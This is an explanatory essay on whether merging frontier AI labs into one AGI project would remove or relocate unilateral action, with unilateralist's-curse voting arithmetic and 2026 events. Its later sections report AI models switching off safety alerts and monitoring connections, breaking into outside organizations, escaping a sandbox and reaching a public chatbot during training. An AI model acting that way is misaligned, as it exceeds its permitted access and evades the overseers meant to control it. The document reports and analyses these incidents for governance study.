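# Whether a Single AGI Project Ends Unilateral Action or Moves It Inside the Project

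## What a single AGI project would be, and what acting alone means

A single AGI project is a proposed organization that would do all frontier artificial intelligence (AI) development for its members, usually a group of governments, while those members ban such development everywhere else. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which loosely means a machine that can do the whole range of work that people do. Today a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, build most of the leading systems, and each decides for itself what to train and release. One of the objections that advocates of a single project raise is that if four laboratories hold back a system they think unsafe, a fifth may release something like it anyway.

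The hope for a single AGI project is that, once all the laboratories had merged, no rival would remain outside to act alone. But a person or government inside the project might still be able to act alone, as a separate laboratory could before, by controlling the project's computers, holding a copy of its systems, or commanding the people who run them.

### AGI, frontier training and model weights

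Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, point out that AGI has no single concrete definition. They quote OpenAI's charter, which describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill defines AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. The difference between "most" and "essentially all" would matter in a treaty, because legal duties would depend on the definition. MacAskill's attached draft treaty provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when a system qualifies as AGI. Members would then have at most five years to replace their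 interim arrangements with permanent ones.

An AI model is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve its output. Frontier training means runs that aim at models at least as capable as the best in existence. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a ban on frontier training needs a stand-in for capability. Hausenloy and colleagues use the amount of computation, and suggested in 2023 that countries forbid runs above 10^24 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) outside the project. They accept that better algorithms will make this measure less reliable, and would lower the threshold over time.

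Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips and a lot of money, but copying a trained one only requires transferring a file. Anyone with the full set of weights and enough computers can run the model, and can often retrain it to remove its safety behavior for a small fraction of the original cost. Much of the worry about acting alone is therefore about who can copy the weights and who can run them.

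### The family of proposals

The most sweeping version is MAGIC, which Hausenloy and colleagues describe as "the world's only advanced AI facility". Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse large training runs, while narrow systems for jobs such as medical imaging or fraud detection would continue as before. Researchers inside would begin with models about as capable as those of 2023 and try to make them provably safe before building anything stronger. If they could not, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The paper names no office that would give the order to stop. A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would also have the consortium prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally.

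Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this. They also allow that MAGIC might be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Even under one treaty, these laboratories might reproduce, on a smaller scale, the rivalry that the treaty was meant to end.

"CERN for AI" borrows its name from the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund and govern together. People use the phrase for quite different things. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a European public laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI, which would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years and be ultimately controlled by its member countries. The laboratory would compete with the American companies at the frontier rather than replace them, so it is not a single project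 in the sense used here.

MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is modeled on the international organization that set up the first global communications satellite network. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the development and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The United States would have a majority of the votes but could not settle the most important questions alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which includes the plan, argues that most of the benefit comes from giving the other members real influence over a few decisions and leaving the United States to run the project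 day to day.

It is less clear how much the members would ban. In MacAskill's summary, they ban all frontier training outside the project, but in his detailed version the ban covers only frontier models for AI research and development, which would leave a good deal of outside work legal. The ban would not bind every country, but those that kept training frontier models would face exclusion from AI-related trade. China could join but would not be a founder. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

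In the simplest version, one government runs the project. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. MacAskill treats a US-only government project as one of the main alternatives to his own proposal for an international one. He prefers an international project chiefly because it would constrain any one country's power, though it would also involve more bureaucracy and more people with secrets to keep. A national project counts as a single project only if the government also forbids private companies to do frontier training, since otherwise it just adds another laboratory.

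### Altman's three endgames

The idea of merging the laboratories has lately reached the people who run them. In the week of 13 October 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described to his staff three ways the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might end. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* is the source of the story, and the other accounts relay it. According to *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, the reporters relied on two people who knew what he said at the meeting, and the briefing is not a formal OpenAI strategy document.

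Altman reportedly favored an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. As Infobae describes it, the body would audit the most powerful systems before launch and monitor the world's use of computing power. The laboratories would stay separate.

He called the next option the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The leading laboratories would merge into one organization modeled on CERN. According to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, they might instead channel their research through a single consortium that supplies models to the participating nations. Either way, the appeal is that with no competitors left, nobody has a reason to rush out a stronger system with too few checks.

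The remaining option was the "Eliezer plan", which Altman named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this plan, one developer builds an AI that can improve itself, pulls far ahead economically and cuts its rivals off from chips. Altman called this outcome "terrible" and told staff that he had included it only for completeness. Like the merger, it would leave a single developer, but nobody else would have agreed to it, and no member states would have a say in what that developer did next.

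OpenAI plans to choose within a year which path to back, Infobae reports. Altman told staff that the company must not lose ground in the meantime. In public, he and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, have called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. That proposal fits the first endgame much better than the merger. So does the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up to regulate themselves and hope to launch around the turn of the year. It would leave the companies competing and free to decide what to build, though Infobae presents it as a reduced form of the merger.

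### No such project exists yet

As of early December 2026, nobody has founded a single AGI project, and none of the leading laboratories has announced a merger with another. The closest effort is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December. The official communiqué, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), presents it as a public-private effort to advance European research in "sovereign" AI. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion in resources for its first phase and a plan, still under study, for the seven states to contribute 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. That would equal about 11,400 chips running continuously, far fewer than in the clusters that train frontier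 models.

The European AI laboratory should start work in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. In these accounts, its members neither ban frontier training elsewhere nor merge existing companies into it. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) reports that President Macron said at the same summit that Europe could win a race with the United States and China. Europe has started one more competitor, with pooled computing time.

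### What counts as acting alone

Merging five laboratories into one project would not end unilateral action if several people or governments inside it could each do serious harm without asking the others. The argument for a single project is usually based on the number of organizations, but the proposals seem to be designed with this risk in mind. Forethought's plan would give the founding members' leaders access to kill switches for the project's data centers and would divide the encrypted weights among those members, in both cases "to guard against defection by the US", the project's largest member. Hausenloy and colleagues want background checks and "lifestyle monitoring" for MAGIC's scientists. The risk of unilateral action inside a single project doesn't make it worse than five laboratories, since it could still have fewer people able to act alone and better security, but comparing the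 two requires examining who inside the project could act alone and how it is secured.

A useful unit of analysis is the unilateral decision point, meaning a person, group or state that can cause a grave outcome without anyone else's agreement. Three tests identify these points.

To act alone, an actor must be able to take the action in practice, whether or not the rules allow it. An engineer who can read the full weights and carry them out of the building is able to leak them. A government that holds only one fragment of an encrypted model cannot run it.

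An actor acts alone only if it does not need anyone else's consent. This is hard to judge because most orders need somebody to carry them out. A director who tells engineers to deploy a system depends on their obedience, since a mass refusal would stop the order. The director depends on them much less if he or she can replace those who refuse, or give the same instruction to AI systems. It seems reasonable to count consent as necessary only when the actor cannot get around the person who withholds it.

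The effect must also be one that others cannot easily undo. Publishing a model's weights meets this condition because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a halted training run can resume the next day. Many cases fall between these two, and what counts as "easily" is a matter of judgment.

None of the tests concerns motive. A person who acts alone may be malicious, but may just as well be sincere and mistaken. When many sincere people can each take the same step, the one most optimistic about it decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

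It also helps to separate release acts from stopping acts. A release act lets something out or pushes ahead, such as leaking weights, deploying against safety advice, or starting a forbidden training run. A stopping act halts or blocks something, such as a shutdown, a veto, or a refusal to carry out an order. Which kind an act is depends on its effect, which may differ from its outward form. 虎嗅网 describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October, in which its models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring connections while helping to repair systems. These were release acts because they meant work could continue unmonitored.

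The distinction between acting alone to release a model and acting alone to block it matters because a safeguard against one tends to create chances for the other. If a deployment needs the agreement of every member state, no state can release the model alone, but any state can block it. Blocking is usually easier to reverse than releasing, which is a reason to accept more people having the power to stop a model than to release it. But a long shutdown may let a less careful developer outside the project take the lead, or cut off a service that hospitals have come to depend on.

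Five kinds of actor inside a single project might pass the three tests. In the table, "safety authority" means the board or office with formal power to forbid a training run or a deployment.

| Actor | Possible release act | Possible stopping act |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders: the project's director, or the head of a leading government | Deploying a system after the safety authority has forbidden it | Ordering the whole project to shut down |
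| Rival teams and AI agents | Starting a training run that nobody approved | Withholding work that the rest of the project needs |
| Member states | Seizing the computers on their territory and running the model alone | Using a kill switch or a veto |
| Leakers | Copying the weights to an outsider | None to speak of |
| Insiders who act from conscience | Publishing secret material as a warning | Refusing an order, or switching a system off |

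The rows overlap. A head of government may act through the project's chain of command or through the police and army of a member state, and safeguards that would stop the first might not stop the second. An engineer who publishes the weights because she believes the project's owners are about to abuse them is both a leaker and a conscientious insider. Encryption and access controls would work the same way against her as against a spy. A safe way to report her fears might have kept her from leaking, but it would have made no difference to the spy.

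## How risk depends on who can act and who must agree

The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning actors decides for everyone, gets worse as more people are able to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of twenty nations that can each cool the Earth by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and the planet cools. In a real case, the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, partly for hunting. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

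### The unilateralist's curse

Let V* be the true value of some initiative to everyone it affects, positive if it does good on balance and negative if it does harm. Any of N actors can carry it out, and none of them knows V*. Each makes an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and average zero, so no actor is biased toward acting.

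If the initiative is harmful, each actor has some probability p of wrongly thinking it good. In symbols, p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. One actor holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance P that at least one goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues work through a case where V* = −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor carries out the harmful act when its error is larger than +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. The probability that at least one actor does so is 29.2% with two actors, 49.9% with four (they describe this as just passing 50%), 57.8% with five, and 82.2% with ten.

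The problem in this model comes from the group acting on its highest estimate, not from selfishness or bias. As the group grows, the highest of many independent estimates rises further above the truth, even though their average gets closer to it. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates the prize tends to win it and overpay.

A good initiative is lost only if every actor misjudges it, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas note in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier working paper. With V* = +1 and five actors, that happens about once in 10,000 cases.

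### Giving the decision to one person

The actors could reduce the risk by sharing their estimates. If five people acted on the average of their estimates, they would carry out the harmful act only 1.3% of the time. But secrecy may prevent them from sharing, and people often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

Actors can also discount their own optimism without talking to anyone. An actor who favors going ahead can ask how good the initiative is likely to be, given that everyone else has considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when V* is drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. With two actors, each should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. If four actors follow that rule, the harmful act in the example goes ahead 8.8% of the time instead of 49.9%, while a beneficial act of the same size (V* = +1)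 still goes ahead 94% of the time. The researchers doubt that people can do this calculation in practice, since they seldom know the numbers it requires.

The remedy that matters most for a single project is to give the decision to one designated person. The paper's deliberately silly example is a rule that only the tallest actor may decide. If all five actors follow it, the risk of the harmful act falls from 57.8% to 15.9%, even though no one's judgment has improved. Merging laboratories is meant to work the same way, by replacing several decisions with one. The drawback is that the good act now goes ahead 84.1% of the time rather than almost always.

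If the tallest of the five gets the decision, the risk depends largely on who that is. Suppose four of them would each go wrong 1% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time. If all five can act separately, the probability of the harmful act is 32.8%. Giving the decision to one of the careful four lowers it to 1%, but giving it to the fifth lowers it only to 30%.

Bostrom and colleagues do not expect anyone to adopt the tallest rule, and prefer that actors defer to existing institutions or hold a vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced in the laboratory) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference the next year settled on guidelines. Deferring to national law works less well when the effects cross borders, because the curse then operates between nations, and the nation with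 the most optimistic view of the initiative will be the most likely to allow it.

If only those able to act can vote, the result may lean toward acting, because people who thought the initiative a bad idea may never have developed the means to act. A vote among five governments also does little to restrain one that has a working copy of the model and is ready to run it whatever the result. This is one reason some proposals split the decryption keys among the member states.

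### When any one member can block

The model also applies in reverse, when any one actor can spoil a good initiative. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world would weep for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he was not released. Their main real example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They grant that some vetoes reflect national interest, while others may reflect an honest but mistaken view of what is good for everyone.

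The same arithmetic applies, with the sign changed, when a good act with V* = +1 needs the approval of all five members. Each member approves it with probability 84.1%, so all five approve it only 42.2% of the time. The other 57.8% of the time at least one member blocks it, because the decision depends on the most pessimistic member.

### Requiring several to agree

Between "any one may act" and "all must agree" lie the threshold rules, under which an act needs the approval of at least k of n people. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, an economics paper about how organizations choose projects, give the general formula. If each of n members approves a proposal independently with probability p, the chance that at least k approve is

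h(k, n) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. Setting k = 1 gives back the formula for the unilateralist's curse. For five members with the same errors as before, the results are:

| Approvals needed, out of five | Harmful act (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good act (V* = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
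| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% |

A single designated person scores 15.9% and 84.1%. Requiring two approvals out of five is therefore slightly riskier than letting one person decide, although it sounds safer. A majority of three does better than a single person in both columns.

The number of people entitled to approve an act matters as much as the number of approvals required. If a project keeps a rule of three signatures but doubles the number of people who can sign from five to ten, the chance that a harmful act gets three signatures rises from 3.1% to 20.3%. An organization could easily make this change by accident as it grows.

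The best choice of k depends on how bad the mistakes are. Raising k from three approvals to four blocks a further 2.8 percentage points of harmful acts, but also 15 points of good ones. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, this is worthwhile only when a harmful act does more than 5.3 times as much damage as a good act does good. Raising k from four to five is worthwhile only when that ratio is above 149. Someone who thinks a bad deployment could end human civilization may readily accept that the ratio is that high. Someone who expects mostly recoverable accidents would choose three or four.

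Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, reached a similar rule in a different way. He asked which voting rule would minimize total losses among nations that each want a different amount of geoengineering. If too much is three times as bad as too little, an increase should need three-quarters of the votes and a reduction only one-quarter. He called his plan for a world assembly with such a rule naive, and his proof assumes that all nations agree on how much worse one error is than the other. Still, the rule seems well suited to an AI project, where a release is usually harder to undo than a halt.

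All these figures are based on the assumption that people judge a proposal the same way whatever the rule. Sah and Stiglitz show that this is rational for members who share a goal and are right more often than wrong. Real committee members may read the file less carefully when they know four colleagues will read it too. If so, the table makes high thresholds look better than they are.

### When the approvers share a mistake

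A bigger weakness is the assumption that approvers judge independently. Five board members may all rely on one evaluation team's report, or ask the same AI system to summarize it. An error in the report or summary could then mislead all five, making their approvals closer to a single check than to five separate ones.

Suppose instead, in the example, that one time in five the members all rely on a shared source and reach the same verdict, which is wrong 15.9% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. Each member is as reliable as before, but the chance that a harmful act gets three approvals rises from 3.1% to 5.7%, and the chance that it gets all five rises from 0.01% to 3.2%. Adding members or requiring more signatures cannot push the risk below 3.2%, because one time in five the members are all making the same judgment.

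Majority voting can tolerate some correlation, as Bostrom and colleagues note in a footnote to the working paper, and 5.7% is still far better than 15.9%. The loss is greatest for the strictest rules, which look best in theory.

When any one person can act alone, a shared influence on everyone's judgment reduces the risk slightly, from 57.8% to 49.4%, because a group whose members judge alike is less likely to include an optimist. Independent judgment therefore increases the risk when each person can act alone and reduces it when several must agree.

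A reader's comment on Hornbein's essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90% take their view on some topic from one guru. A naive count then makes any action the guru supports look broadly agreed, and any action the guru opposes look unilateral. The other 10% may have reached their view independently, so their agreement may be better evidence. The commenter's advice is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". For its threshold rule to work, a project has to protect members who disagree, even though their disagreement makes them seem unreliable.

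### The effective count

It is useful to put these arrangements on one scale. The effective count, which is this reference's own measure, is the number of independent actors, each able to act alone and each with the same chance p of doing so wrongly, that would give the same overall risk P. Solving the formula for N gives

effective count = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Five people who can each act alone have an effective count of 5, and one designated person has a count of 1. A count below 1 means that the arrangement is safer than leaving the matter to one person of the same reliability.

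| Approvals needed, out of five | Effective count, independent judgment | Effective count, judgment shared one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 5 | less than 0.01 | 0.19 |

Using logarithms lets us add counts across independent routes to the same outcome. Suppose that a project's board needs three votes out of five to deploy a system, but one official outside the board can also order a deployment. The board contributes 0.18 and the official 1, for a total of 1.18 and a risk of 18.5%. Making the board stricter would barely change the total, but removing the official's power to bypass it would cut the risk to 3.1%.

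The count depends on the chance of error assumed for each actor, so it is meaningful only when that chance is stated. Two approvals out of five count as 1.16 if each member errs 15.9% of the time, but as only 0.10 if each errs 1% of the time. Requiring several approvals therefore reduces risk by a far larger factor in a careful group than in a careless one. Nobody knows the real chance of error for a laboratory director or a defense minister, so the count can compare two arrangements under the same assumption but cannot predict how often either will fail.

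### Repeated decisions and selfish actors

The model covers a single decision, but an AI project would face many, and a safety rule that looks excellent for one decision may be mediocre over the project's life. If a board that needs three votes out of five considers twenty harmful proposals like the one in the example, and judges each one independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is about 47%. In terms of the effective count, twenty decisions at 0.18 each add up to about 3.7.

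The actors also would not all be altruists. When people want different things, someone who acts alone has not necessarily misjudged the common good, so the word "curse" fits less well. The most eager actor can still decide the outcome for everyone, though. In Weitzman's model, each nation cares only about its own climate, and geoengineering is so cheap that any nation could do it alone. Without rules, the nation that wants the most geoengineering gets its way, and all the others get more than they want. Weitzman calls that nation the free driver, in contrast to the free rider, who leaves others to pay.

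Rivalry can change who acts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI between two players who would both suffer from a catastrophe. Each may believe its own safety work is better than its rival's. If so, the more a player fears catastrophe, the sooner it will try to reach AGI first, even if its own safety work is inadequate. The paper calls this a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism looks different, because the least worried actor goes ahead in the original model and the most worried does in this one. Sharing information might make the optimist in the original model more cautious, but in the race it would help only if it made the rivals trust each other's safety work, or if they could make a binding agreement.

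### Armstrong's objection: institutions already help

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but questions how often it matters. He argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. In this report's terms, the researcher is not really acting alone, since the drug reaches patients only if a series of others also approve it. Armstrong also thinks a single city is unlikely to start geoengineering the planet against everyone else's wishes, because countries now settle such matters through long and tedious negotiations.

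Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three. He also describes how the usual checks can fail. When critics challenged experiments on more dangerous flu viruses, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own, so although several people had approved the work, they shared a cause.

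His argument gives some support to a single project, which would be one way to build the missing institution. The project itself would have to provide the later stages of checking, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Hornbein's objection: acting alone has mostly done good

Hornbein objects more broadly that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress almost everywhere. He lists people who did great good by acting without general consent, including Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. He argues that conformity, group loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage such people, and that new ideas are scarce anyway. He accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for caution, but believes that the dangers there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are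 a minor factor.

Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical point. They write that it is "not at all clear" that the world would have been better off if everyone had followed their advice. In the working paper, they go further and call it embarrassing that the advice seems to tell Galileo to obey the Church. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, or that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Humanity may also have been lucky. They suggest in the working paper that all those unilateral acts may amount to one large bet on science and innovation that happened to pay off.

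The 2016 paper also contains a counterexample to Hornbein's claim about weapons, in which altruists acted alone. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War and that exposing it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether they were wrong.

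The record seems to show that acting alone is worth defending where mistakes are small. If Semmelweis had been wrong, his hospital would have lost very little. A mistaken release of a dangerous AI system might be impossible to correct, and if so, a long history of recoverable mistakes is poor evidence for acting alone.

The objection is stronger for people who refuse or expose something. The working paper compares a powerful group to a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom can destroy it by pulling out. Society is safer if the bosses find it hard to stick together. If a single AGI project came to serve its leaders at everyone else's expense, rules that kept its members from defecting would also protect those leaders.

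## What merging the laboratories removes

If five laboratories merged, they would no longer have to race each other, one organization instead of five would decide whether to build a dangerous system, and one set of defenses would guard against theft. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage hopes that many countries and companies will pool their resources in one civilian project to develop AI "securely, safely, and in the global interest", though he isn't sure this is the right overall plan.

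Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine these hopes in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note updated in March 2025. They conclude, with many doubts, that merging would probably do more harm than good. They consider only western developers, so China remains a rival in their analysis.

Many of the people who could act alone inside a merged project can do so already. Each leading laboratory has a chief who can order a launch, staff who work with the weights, and a home government that might try to take control. A merger would replace five chiefs with one and combine the staffs. New decision points would come mostly from shared ownership, such as a member state holding its own copy of the model.

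### Fewer rivals to outrun

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merger would reduce the pressure on western developers to rush and neglect safety, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and governments could slow separate companies by law. Rivals can also push each other toward safety. A company may look for flaws in a competitor's system, publish safety research to seem more responsible, or build a safer product because customers want one and can tell the difference.

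Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long tried to start a "race to the top," in which companies compete on safety. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that he has become convinced that investing in safety is not enough and that companies must also improve their models more slowly. His change of view weakens the hope that competition will make AI safe without help from regulators.

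The effect on the race with China could go either way. If pooling all western chips sped up American development, the United States would have a longer lead and could use some of it to pause when AI became dangerous. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that China might respond by merging its own laboratories, or by trying to slow American development, perhaps with a blockade of Taiwan. The merged project might also be slowed by bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. And if governments had set it up to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause, however long their lead.

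### Each extra project is another gamble

Some readers replied that Hadshar and Davidson had left out an important argument for merging. Anyone who builds an AGI risks building a misaligned one, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in this way, five independent projects have a 22.6% chance of causing at least one. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but the cause is different. Five laboratories could avoid the curse by agreeing completely about the dangers, and each would still add its own risk of misalignment. Most of the joint risk may come from the least careful laboratory, as with the one reckless actor among five in the earlier example.

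A merger reduces this risk only if the merged project builds fewer systems, or learns enough from each to make the next one safer. A single project that built five systems, each with a 5% risk, would be as dangerous as five laboratories that each built one. The risk per system can also change. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects comparing AI development to a roll of the dice, because the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their models.

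More projects may also mean more chances to succeed. Suppose each laboratory has an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable way to make AGI safe. Five laboratories would have a 92% chance of finding at least one solution, compared with 40% for a single project. But if safety required all five to succeed, the chance would be 1%.

The main question is whether one laboratory's success can protect everyone from another's failure. Doubters say that attacking is easier than defending. For example, an engineered pandemic might kill people faster than even a friendly AI could develop and distribute a vaccine. They also expect companies to be reluctant to share a valuable safety method with competitors. Optimists reply that one laboratory could change how all the others behave, for example by showing in experiments that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power. Extra attempts to build AGI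 may help while people can still contain a failed system, and hurt once they cannot. That would favor merging late, but people might not recognize the right time until it has passed.

The accidents of 2026 suggest that the laboratories' gambles are not fully independent. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from four companies. OpenAI's broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's into three organizations, Google's into three companies, and Meta's into one. Meta and Google said their models' break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability. Similar mistakes at several companies probably have a common cause, such as similar testing methods, so a merged project might well have made the same mistake.

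A single project would have had a better chance to learn from the incident, though. Google's break-ins took place in May, but the company disclosed them only on 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed their own. Inside one organization, the May incident could have served as a warning to the other teams, if the people who knew about it had passed it on.

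### Fewer places to defend

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and government help for security. Hadshar and Davidson agree that, other things being equal, this makes theft harder. But a single project would also be a more attractive target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious, leaving it less time to prepare. Its size also matters, because a project with as many employees and buildings as the companies it replaced would have roughly as many people and entrances to watch.

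An example with invented numbers illustrates how these effects trade off. Suppose a determined attacker has a 50% chance of robbing the merged project but only a 33% chance of robbing each of three separate laboratories, because it has to divide its effort and wants each prize less. It then has a 70% chance of robbing at least one of the three. The merged project is still safer, but it carries as much risk as about 1.7 of the separate laboratories. The three laboratories would be safer only if the chance of robbing each one fell below about 21%.

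The comparison changes if the laboratories are not equally well protected. Suppose four have a 10% chance of losing their weights and a fifth has a 50% chance. The risk that at least one loses them is 67%. Halving the risk at the first four lowers that only to 59%, while bringing the fifth up to their standard lowers it to 41%. A merger could remove this weak point, but so could a law that set minimum security standards for all five. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government would be able and willing to provide or require good security at several companies, but they say they are not experts on this and that good security might be possible only for a single project.

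They also argue that merging may do little to stop China from stealing the weights, because China has great resources and would want the weights of a single American project even more. Merging would probably do more to keep the weights from less capable groups.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, raises a problem specific to international projects. A "CERN for AGI" would have trouble preventing espionage because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. CERN can accept this risk because its physics is not dangerous to share.

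### The cost in concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson argue against merging the laboratories mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing laboratories employ people with the technical skill to notice and expose wrongdoing at another company. They also have a strong reason to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of the world access. Merging would remove both checks. A single project would also probably work more closely with the American government, because the president and officials would have only one project to deal with. A small group could then seize lasting control.

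A merged project could keep some of these checks by design. It could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its rules could forbid it from lobbying politicians or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson object that the project might drop these policies once it was powerful enough. By contrast, a company with competitors must keep selling to survive.

They describe their verdict as "very uncertain" and list ways it could be wrong. China might not speed up much in response to a western merger, or governments might fail to regulate several companies well. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who puts it much higher might reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for fewer gambles.

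Hadshar and Davidson are not convinced that training costs, the leader's advantage or a government takeover will make a merger inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, for example, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Hadshar and Davidson expect the difference between good and bad versions of a single project, or of several projects, to matter more than the number of projects.

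### Which rivals paused in 2026

Competition does not always beat caution, since two leading laboratories paused training in 2026 while others were close behind. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own.

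OpenAI paused again in September. It said on 30 November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". It complained that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of TechCrunch's reporting, the pause followed a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

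On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

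Google does not appear to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This is weak evidence, because the site mostly republishes other people's material and a company can release finished models while its next training run is paused.

It is also hard to know how much the pauses set Anthropic back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that outsiders never saw Anthropic's original schedule and cannot check when pretraining begins. Anthropic released new models on 9 November and went public ten days later. Its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, yet its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought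 of the delay.

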